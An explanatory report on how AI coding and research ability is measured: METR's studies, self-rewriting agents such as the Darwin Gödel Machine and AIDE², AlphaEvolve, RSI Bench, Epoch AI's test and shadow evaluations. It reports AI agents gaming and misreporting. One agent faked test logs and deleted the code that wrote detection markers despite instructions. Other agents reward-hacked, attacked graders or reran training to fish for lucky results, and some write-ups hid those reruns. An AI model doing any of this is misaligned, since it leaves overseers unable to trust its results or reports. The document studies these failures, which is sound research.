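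The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage. They had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after criticism, and METR thinks better prompting or feedback could solve many of the problems. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, although OpenAI's audit found tests that reject correct work. METR checked 31 failing patches from 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask a contributor to add.

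Maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this difference is weak. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Timing developers with and without AI

A patch that maintainers would reject can still save a developer time as a first draft. To measure the time saved, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The measure was

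S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not raise the score by producing more code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but their tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. After the trial, they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The developers misjudged AI's effect on their own work, which is a reason to be cautious about the staff surveys that AI companies use to measure productivity.

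The trial tested early-2025 tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, with people who knew their projects unusually well. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. METR began a second trial in August 2025, and METR (2026) reports the results below, where the ranges are confidence intervals.

| Trial | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI |
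|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

The change from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up fits with better tools, but METR calls the new data only very weak evidence of the size of that change. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, in case the coin flip required him to do them without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks and people for which AI probably helps most. Lower pay may have added to the problem. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long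 a task had taken.

METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis from 2026, indicates how large the bias could be. It starts from an overall speed-up of about 6%, which rises to 20% under deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers.

METR has since added surveys to its methods. In its May 2026 survey, it asked people how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work, but warned that respondents find such questions hard to answer accurately (METR, 2026).

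### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages their successful times. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the attempts. People review those that look like reward hacking.
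3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has roughly the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. The curve works like the Elo formula, with the task as the opponent and human time setting its rating. The horizon describes how hard a task is, and an agent often needs much less time than a person to finish it.

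*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Like an Elo rating, which depends on the pool of opponents, the horizon depends on the tasks used. When METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January and switched to new testing software, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed.

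### Running out of hard tasks

Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires tasks that the model fails. The January collection had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Newer models soon solved so many of the long tasks that estimates of their horizons became very uncertain.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
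|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she considered that guess much too low. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and METR now labels all measurements above that length unreliable.

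Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) found that Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% when the 15% of tasks that are public were left out, mostly because the model had done well on one group of research tasks. Errors in the human times may also have substantially inflated the best models' horizons.

METR responded in November 2026 with a new set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months.

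### Work that people have to grade

Most of METR's earlier tasks had to be self-contained, with a result that software could score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the measure for this and lists differences from real work that METR itself had acknowledged. The tasks involve no cooperation, rarely limit resources and seldom penalise mistakes. Witkin's conclusion that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers goes too far, since a model that can do a week of well-specified programming is plainly more useful than one that can do only an hour. But METR warns that a horizon of eight hours does not mean AI can do a professional's daily work.

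Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require reading a computer screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

The November evaluation added tasks that people grade. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tasks are closer to research than to ordinary office work, but they show that a model can complete a week of programming and still lack judgement that METR's staff need every day.

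GDPval, which covers professional work, also relies on human graders. Experts in each field write the tasks privately, which makes leaks less likely, and trained reviewers judge the whole result. OpenAI recommends this approach but notes that it is resource-intensive. Human graders also vary in their judgments, as METR saw among maintainers, so a useful score needs human work as a baseline.

### Why scores exceed usefulness

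Much of what people want from a piece of work is never written down. A maintainer knows which older versions the software must support and how the project names its functions, and a newcomer learns this from colleagues. Test scores are too high when the tests don't check these unwritten requirements. SWE-bench's tests also sometimes enforce requirements that the description omits, which makes the score too low.

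Someone must also check the work. Suppose a developer would need T minutes to do a task alone, spends c minutes instructing an AI and checking its patch, and can use the patch with probability p. If an unusable patch is worth nothing, the average time with AI is

c + (1 − p) × T

so AI saves time only if c is less than p × T. Take a task of 120 minutes, with 45 minutes of instructing and checking. If half the patches are usable, the average is 105 minutes, a small saving. If only 30% are usable, it is 129 minutes and the AI has slowed the developer down. An expert who could do the task alone in 80 minutes loses time even when half are usable. This simple calculation shows how a model with a respectable test score could have slowed the experts in METR's first trial. It also explains why cheap, reliable checking can matter as much as a better model.

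Benchmark makers also choose tasks that software can easily score, so large redesigns of a project are less likely to be included. The human patches in METR's merge study changed about 17 lines on average, while those in an earlier METR comparison changed more than 500.

Training strengthens this bias. According to Wei's verifier's law, AI is easiest to train on tasks that are easy to check, and benchmarks contain those tasks. Some systems rely on benchmarks even more directly. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, uses benchmark scores to choose which versions to build on.

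### Whether the gap is narrowing

Models have become more useful as well as better at tests. In the merge study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which the tests don't measure. In a later METR experiment, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model in a public competition. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the competition's maintainer judged that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were unoriginal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' unaided success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

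Usefulness has risen, but so have test scores, so the gap between them has not necessarily closed. OpenAI's 46% implies a 50% horizon of about three hours on its own work, while METR's tests put the best models at around a week. The two figures come from different tasks and success standards, but the difference is large. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's data predicted.

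Four months of estimates from one company are not enough to establish the trend. Developers' reluctance to work without AI suggests that they find it useful, but the developers in the first trial also thought it was helping them. The most direct evidence would come from repeating the merge study with 2026 models, letting the models respond to a maintainer's criticism, and recording how much maintainer time each accepted patch took.

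## Coding agents that rewrite themselves: gains limited by the test that selects them

When a coding agent rewrites its own code, its benchmark score guides the process and measures its progress, so a flaw in the benchmark distorts both. The best-known agent of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each change on a benchmark instead.

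### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

A coding agent consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it, which contains its instructions, its tools and the steps it follows. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites only the surrounding code, and the language model never changes. The starting agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The system then repeated this cycle 80 times:

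1. Software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, and the benchmark's tests decide which ones it has solved.
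5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. Software discards the rest.

To save money, each agent first attempted 10 tasks, and the better ones attempted 50 more. On SWE-bench, only agents that solved over 40% of these and ranked in the archive's top two went on to 200 tasks. One SWE-bench run still took about two weeks.

### The gains and the checks on them

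The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. It scored far higher on Polyglot than Aider, an agent that people had developed against the same benchmark for over a year.

Because the model stayed the same, the gains came from using it better. For example, the final SWE-bench agent could replace one passage of a file without overwriting the rest. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

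Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. In the first, the starting agent made all the changes, so the editor never improved. Gains tapered off early, which suggests that a better coding agent was also a better editor of its own code. The second version had no archive and always modified the newest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. In the full system, the agent that scored best on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

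They also tested the evolved agents with other models and on benchmarks that had played no part in selecting them:

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

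The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, which is good evidence that its changes were generally useful. The evidence for transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench is weak. If that test used 200 tasks, as the model comparisons did, the 4.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### Removing the markers

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing that all its tests had passed, when it had not run any. The fake log could not raise the SWE-bench score, because the benchmark runs its own tests. But the log entered the agent's context, so the agent carried on as if its code had passed.

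Zhang and colleagues then ran the system for 150 rounds with a different goal, to stop the agent from making up tool calls. Their software added markers to the record whenever the agent used a tool. The agent lost points if these markers appeared in the model's own text, which meant the model was imitating a tool call. The highest possible score was 2.

One agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes because it deleted the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The detector therefore found nothing, even though the underlying problem remained.

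The agents could not see the detector while modifying themselves, and Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated more often when it was visible. However, the agents could edit the code that produced the markers used for detection. The researchers caught the cheating because the archive records every change. Someone who looked only at the scores would have picked the cheating agent as the best.

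### Picking the best of many noisy variants

A score can also overstate progress when no agent has cheated. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent solved about 14% of both, so the gain was 24 points on the selection tasks and 16.5 points on the full benchmark, which includes them.

One cause is luck. Suppose 80 variants of an agent are equally good, and each has a 30% chance of solving any task. On a test of 50 tasks, the average variant will solve 15, but the best of the 80 will solve about 23 on average, or 46%. A developer who reported this score would be claiming a 16-percentage-point improvement when no variant is better than any other.

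The table shows the average score of the best variant when every variant's true success rate is 30%.

| Variants compared | Best score on 50 tasks | Best score on 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 35% |
| 80 | 46% | 38% |

A longer test reduces the illusory gain but does not remove it. Testing the winner once on fresh tasks removes it, because the winner's expected score there is again 30%.

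Luck of this kind could explain the whole gap on Polyglot. If five agents each had a true success rate of 30.7%, the best score among them on 50 tasks would average about 38%. This calculation somewhat overstates the effect, because real variants attempt the same tasks and tend to solve the same easy ones. The agent may also have adapted to those 50 tasks. The 50.0% on SWE-bench was also measured on tasks used for selection, but few agents reached the 200-task stage, so luck probably added less to it.

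### Why the selecting test sets a ceiling

The loop can only favour improvements that the test detects. Well before an agent solves every task, the noise in a 50-task test hides improvements of a few points. The loop also gives no advantage to qualities that the test doesn't measure, such as readable code. As scores on SWE-bench Verified approach the maximum, selection would increasingly favour agents that happen to guess what the faulty tests require.

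A self-improving agent's progress stalls once the test used to select it no longer separates the candidates. Alex Iacob, a PhD student quoted in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, says such an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it", and his group saw progress stall in its own long searches with a fixed evaluator. His statement is slightly too strong, since selection on SWE-bench also doubled an agent's score on Polyglot.

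### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The group's answer is to improve the evaluator along with the agent. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, take the name from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving just to keep up with one another. Their system works in stages:

1. During each stage, the evaluator stays frozen, so all agents face the same standard. Possible replacements for it evolve in the same archive.
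2. At the end of the stage, software compares the current evaluator with its challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewing, the anchor is a set of real papers with their accept or reject decisions. For proof grading, it is human grades of Olympiad solutions.
3. If a challenger does better, it replaces the current evaluator.
4. Software then deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, and agents earn new ones when the search returns to them.

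Step 2 compares evaluators by the lower end of the plausible range for their accuracy, which makes an evaluator less likely to win by luck. For example, an evaluator that gets 8 of 10 examples right has a higher raw score than one that gets 75 of 100 right. But the lower end is about 53% for the first and 67% for the second, so the second wins.

Deleting old scores matters because the old standard would otherwise still affect how agents are ranked. When the researchers kept the old scores, the ranking barely changed after they switched to a new evaluator.

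An evaluator can become stricter than the anchor alone would make it. The researchers found that AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones, so they collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded the next generation of reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer that rejected everything would do badly on the anchor. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and agreed with the known decisions 80% of the time, though a more lenient reviewer was more accurate. Equal acceptance rates are a sensible target only if the two groups of papers are about equally good, which nobody had checked independently.

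The table compares the system with a similar search that used a fixed evaluator. DeepSWE is a benchmark of newly written software tasks.

| Task | Fixed evaluator | Improving evaluator | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 75.0% | 82.1% | Tests on held-out tasks |
| Polyglot | 69.9% | 71.7% | Tests on held-out tasks |
| Writing papers | 21.8% accepted | 38.8% accepted | Four AI reviewers |
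| Writing proofs, shorter search | 3.73 out of 7 | 3.73 out of 7 | Three AI graders |
| Writing proofs, longer search | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 | Three AI graders |

The coding results are the most convincing because they come from ordinary tests, but the leads are not large. The published DeepSWE percentages are all consistent with a total of 112 attempts. If that is the total, the lead is only eight attempts, and chance could explain some of it.

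The paper-writing result is much weaker evidence. No person read the papers, and one of the four AI reviewers came from the system itself. The reviewers also disagreed widely, accepting between 5% and 86% of the papers from the best writer, which a longer search had found. In proof writing, the advantage over a human-designed pipeline disappears when the system's own grader is left out, with average scores of 4.03 and 4.08.

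Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded improvement, measured against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended improvement, in which a system also changes its own criteria with no fixed anchor. The Red Queen system falls between the two. Its anchor prevents the kind of drift seen in R-Zero, where nothing outside the model checked its labels. But the anchor also limits the evaluator to what its examples can measure, as Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge in an online account of the work. They describe their results as early and based on short searches.

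### AIDE²: eight days without people

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a higher score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, the agent improves a program, guided by a public score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps the new version only if its solutions score higher on private data that the inner agent never sees. Every version gets the same budget per task, so none can win by using more. The language models again stay fixed.

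The system ran for eight days without human help. It proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 by the same measure. Two other complete runs kept two and four rewrites.

Some of the seven could have been lucky, since the outer loop used the private grade for selection 99 times. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that had no influence on the run. Three covered familiar kinds of work, and on the fourth the agents had to improve a physics-based weather model. The final version matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four. On the weather task, both evolved versions tested found nearly the same large improvement in every run.

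However, the version kept at step 47 did better than the final version on the weather task and on a machine-learning benchmark, although two later rewrites had raised the private grade. Srikanth and colleagues expected some such variation, because the grade averages over different types of task. They also warn that a single lucky result can put a worse agent in charge of the rest of the search.

Reward hacking also fell, although the outer loop did not select for this. The researchers had agents speed up small pieces of code used in training neural networks. The agents could measure each piece's speed in isolation, and the researchers then checked whether the gain held in a full training program. The starting agent hacked the isolated measurement in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32% and the engineers' agent in 39%. The drop from the starting agent is substantial, but the final agent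 hacked only about three fewer cases than the engineers' agent.

The final agent's instructions include a reminder that solutions are scored privately and should be robust, which may have helped. The agent also contains a patch for a faulty scoring script that had crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed. The repair was reasonable, but it shows that the agent's code could affect how a task was scored. Part of the higher grade may be points previously lost to the crashes.

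### Whether a better agent is better at improving

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an improved agent was better at making further improvements. They put the version from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent. Each ran the loop three times for 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The evolved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the engineers' agent, but the researchers consider three runs too few to conclude anything.

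The Darwin Gödel Machine reported a more positive result, but its comparison was easier because the improving agent only had to outperform a deliberately basic starting agent with two tools. Together, the results suggest that self-rewriting can turn a poor improver into a decent one. Neither experiment shows a loop overtaking a good human-designed improver, which accelerating progress would require.

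### AlphaEvolve: scoring by direct measurement

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also has language models propose changes to code and keeps the best results, but it usually improves other programs rather than its own code. A person supplies the evaluator, a fixed program that runs each candidate and measures a property such as its running time. This score measures the goal much more directly than a coding benchmark measures general coding ability.

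Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several results that are easy to verify:

- A new scheduling rule for Google's data centres recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average, and had been in use for over a year.
- A faster way of splitting up a large matrix multiplication sped up that operation by 23% and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.
- A new method multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method for this case, which dates from 1969.

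Selecting the best of many candidates does not inflate an exact score. If one of a thousand methods gives the right product with 48 multiplications, it will still do so when someone else checks it. Running times vary a little, but engineers can easily repeat the measurement.

Even a direct measurement may cover only part of what people want. The operation that became 23% faster apparently takes up about a twentieth of Gemini's training time, so the overall saving was 1%. That saving feeds back into AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, but faster training does not show that the next AlphaEvolve will find better algorithms. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has since become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips, and that it found better rules for managing fast memory in two days, a task that had previously taken people months.

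*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and found that it, too, sometimes exploited gaps in the software that checked its answers. For example, if a checker tests an inequality only at certain points, a function can pass while violating the inequality between them. People can usually close such a gap by checking the final answer exactly, but an agent's general ability is much harder to check this way.

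## AI agents given AI research tasks: results on hidden tests

Benchmark scores tend to be too high when the same benchmark is used to choose among versions of a self-editing agent. Evaluators can avoid this by giving the finished agent an AI research task and grading the result against something the agent has never seen. Three groups published such tests in the second half of 2026. Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and evaluations, used hidden tests to score agents on 45 short tasks. The research group Epoch AI asked agents to match the gain from a published method they did not know. A team led by Princeton researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results.

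### RSI Bench

Scale AI released RSI Bench, named after recursive self-improvement, on 2 December 2026. According to Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, about 60 researchers contributed tasks from ten areas of AI development, such as choosing training data and making models cheaper to run. Each attempt has four steps:

1. The agent receives instructions, code, data, a working baseline method and a validation script that measures its progress. It works in a sealed environment with up to 12 H100-hours, the equivalent of one Nvidia H100 chip running for 12 hours.
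2. The agent edits code, trains models and runs the validation script as often as it likes.
3. When the agent stops or time runs out, it submits its method, a recipe for reproducing it and a written summary.
4. Software copies only the submission into a clean environment and scores it once on a hidden test.

The agent can tune its method to the validation script, but gains that depend on quirks of the validation data should disappear on the hidden test. The final score is

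gap closed = (s − b) / (m − b)

where s is the agent's result on the hidden test, b is the baseline's result and m is the best possible result, such as 100% accuracy. On one task, the baseline solves 11% of the problems. An agent that raises this to 74% gains 63 of a possible 89 points, so it closes 71% of the gap. The formula puts different tasks on one scale, but equal scores can represent very different improvements. Going from 90% to 97.1% also closes 71% of the gap.

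Attempts that end up worse than the baseline get negative scores, down to −100, and invalid submissions get 0. Each model attempts every task three times, and its overall score is the average of all attempts. This avoids the false gains from reporting only the luckiest attempt.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 13 models tested, closing 29.7% of the gap. Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra closed about 25 to 26%. The models made real progress on infrastructure and on post-training, the later stage that teaches a model particular skills and behaviour. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

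Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, and the results support this. A model can score 29.7% by improving a little on every task or a lot on a few, so the score is not a success rate like OpenAI's 46% for short research tasks. The scale runs to a theoretical best that may be unreachable, so the score also does not mean that the model did 30% as well as a good researcher.

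This could matter particularly for pre-training. Some tasks count zero loss (no prediction error) as the best score, but no model can predict text perfectly. If an agent cut a small language model's loss from 3.28 to 3.00, researchers might consider that a large improvement, but it would close only 8.5% of the gap to zero. The budget of 12 H100-hours also leaves little compute for pre-training experiments.

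Scale AI also keeps only tasks that are still hard for frontier models, which lowers the average score. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how much AI research they could do. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 4.8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the same test, and the two models came out within about a month of each other.

### Protecting the grader

A hidden test is only useful if the agent cannot access the test or its scoring code. The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that agents under evaluation may target the grading.

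Every task in RSI Bench has to pass eight checks:

1. **Proposal review.** Reviewers check that the task leaves room for improvement, has a realistic budget and states what must carry over from the validation data to the hidden test.
2. **Automatic checks.** Software runs 26 tests of the task's format, and a language model reviews the task against 43 criteria.
3. **An empty submission.** A submission that changes nothing must come back as invalid.
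4. **Baseline measurement.** Scale AI reruns the baseline to find its average score on the hidden test and how much that score varies.
5. **Anti-cheat trials.** Agents try to break the grader instead of solving the task, and the developers have to fix any exploit that works.
6. **Agent trials.** Four frontier agents attempt the task three times each under the real budget.
7. **Transcript review.** A model reads the record of every trial for rule-breaking before the score counts.
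8. **Human review.** Two Scale AI researchers check that the task is well specified, still hard and able to separate weaker models from stronger ones.

The anti-cheat trials are much like training an adversary against KataGo, so a failed search for exploits is only weak evidence that the grader is safe. A changed task goes through all eight checks again, but an unchanged grader can also become unsafe because newer agents may find exploits that older ones missed.

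How evaluators count cheating can also affect a measured result more than the model's ability does. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model's 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

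### Rediscovering a published method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval covers a whole research project, from the first idea to the final write-up. The agents had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI then compared their gains with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

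GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, about 250 times the maximum for an RSI Bench task if the chips were similar. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access. The score was

share of the human gain = (agent's result − baseline) / (SDPO's result − baseline)

This is the same formula as RSI Bench's, but with a human result in place of the theoretical best, which can change the score a lot. For example, if a baseline scores 40 out of 100, the human method 50 and the agent 43.5, the agent has achieved 35% of the human gain but closed less than 6% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The human method has closed only 17% of that gap.

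Only one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved on the baseline, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its technique made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and left out gains it considered out of scope, the share fell to 15%.

Epoch AI rejected an improvement claimed by Fable 5. The model had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good result by chance more likely, and described them in its transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol also repeated runs in this way, and the transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores.

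The write-ups obscured much of this. Fable 5's mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both described their techniques in detail, although the techniques had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. They would still have misled readers, and Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves.

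Epoch AI also tested models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO but never mentioned the method, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 scored below the original even when given the paper's text. The models therefore had trouble implementing the idea as well as finding one.

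The test has so far used only one human method, which may have been unusually hard or easy to rediscover. Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the underlying model may be more capable than this failure suggests.

### Shadow evaluations

Scale AI and Epoch AI both chose the metric that the agents had to improve. In much research, the hard part is deciding what to measure and which evidence would settle a question. Some developers have tested whether AI can do this by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers do not know who wrote them. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances, and reviewers often disagree. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

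*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluations as an alternative. An agent gets the central question of a good but unpublished paper, and one of the paper's authors grades the agent's answer as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewer has spent months on the same problem.

The experiment used two papers written for NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about detecting when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the expected data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate GPU credits. It could also get feedback from AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper.

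The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the data paper scored 1 ("Strong Reject"). The reviewers liked the literature reviews and said that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented computers that kept crashing. Most researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

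The agents did worse at deciding what to do next:

- **They dropped good ideas too early.** In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the data project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.
- **They did not rethink after criticism.** The reviewer built into the setup never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents answered with caveats and narrower claims, and cited a more lenient AI reviewer in their final reports.
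- **They misjudged their resources.** Both runs used less than half of the $3,000, and one agent declared itself finished with hours left.
- **They ignored instructions.** Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding system, to check whether the surrounding software had caused the earlier problems. This agent found a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing. Its experiments were again too small, and its paper contained nothing new.

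The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use them as verifiers in training. But both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones or would reject any paper.

The human grades may also be biased. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They were also co-authors of the evaluation, and some of its core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed this and published the reviews. The scores were so low that bias probably did not decide the outcome, though it could have if the papers had been close to acceptance.

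### What each design can detect

| | RSI Bench | Epoch AI's test | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point | A baseline and the best possible score | The gain from one human method | The standard of a leading conference |
| Verifier | A program with a hidden test | Measured scores, with researchers checking how the agent got them | An author of the unpublished paper |
| What the agent could influence | Its validation score | Which of many runs it reported | How it presented its findings |
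| Can detect | Measurable improvements and differences between models | Whether an agent can match a human discovery, and whether its method is new | Weak evidence, poor choices and lack of originality |
| Cannot detect | Whether an idea is new or important | Good ideas that do not raise the chosen score | Small differences in ability |

Only the shadow evaluations could have shown that the agents were answering the question badly, because a scoring program would have needed a numerical measure of how convincing an answer is, fixed in advance. But RSI Bench can compare 13 models on 45 tasks, while two papers are too few to show much about research in general. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), a shorter account by members of the shadow-evaluation team, reports that analysing the agents' logs took over a hundred hours.

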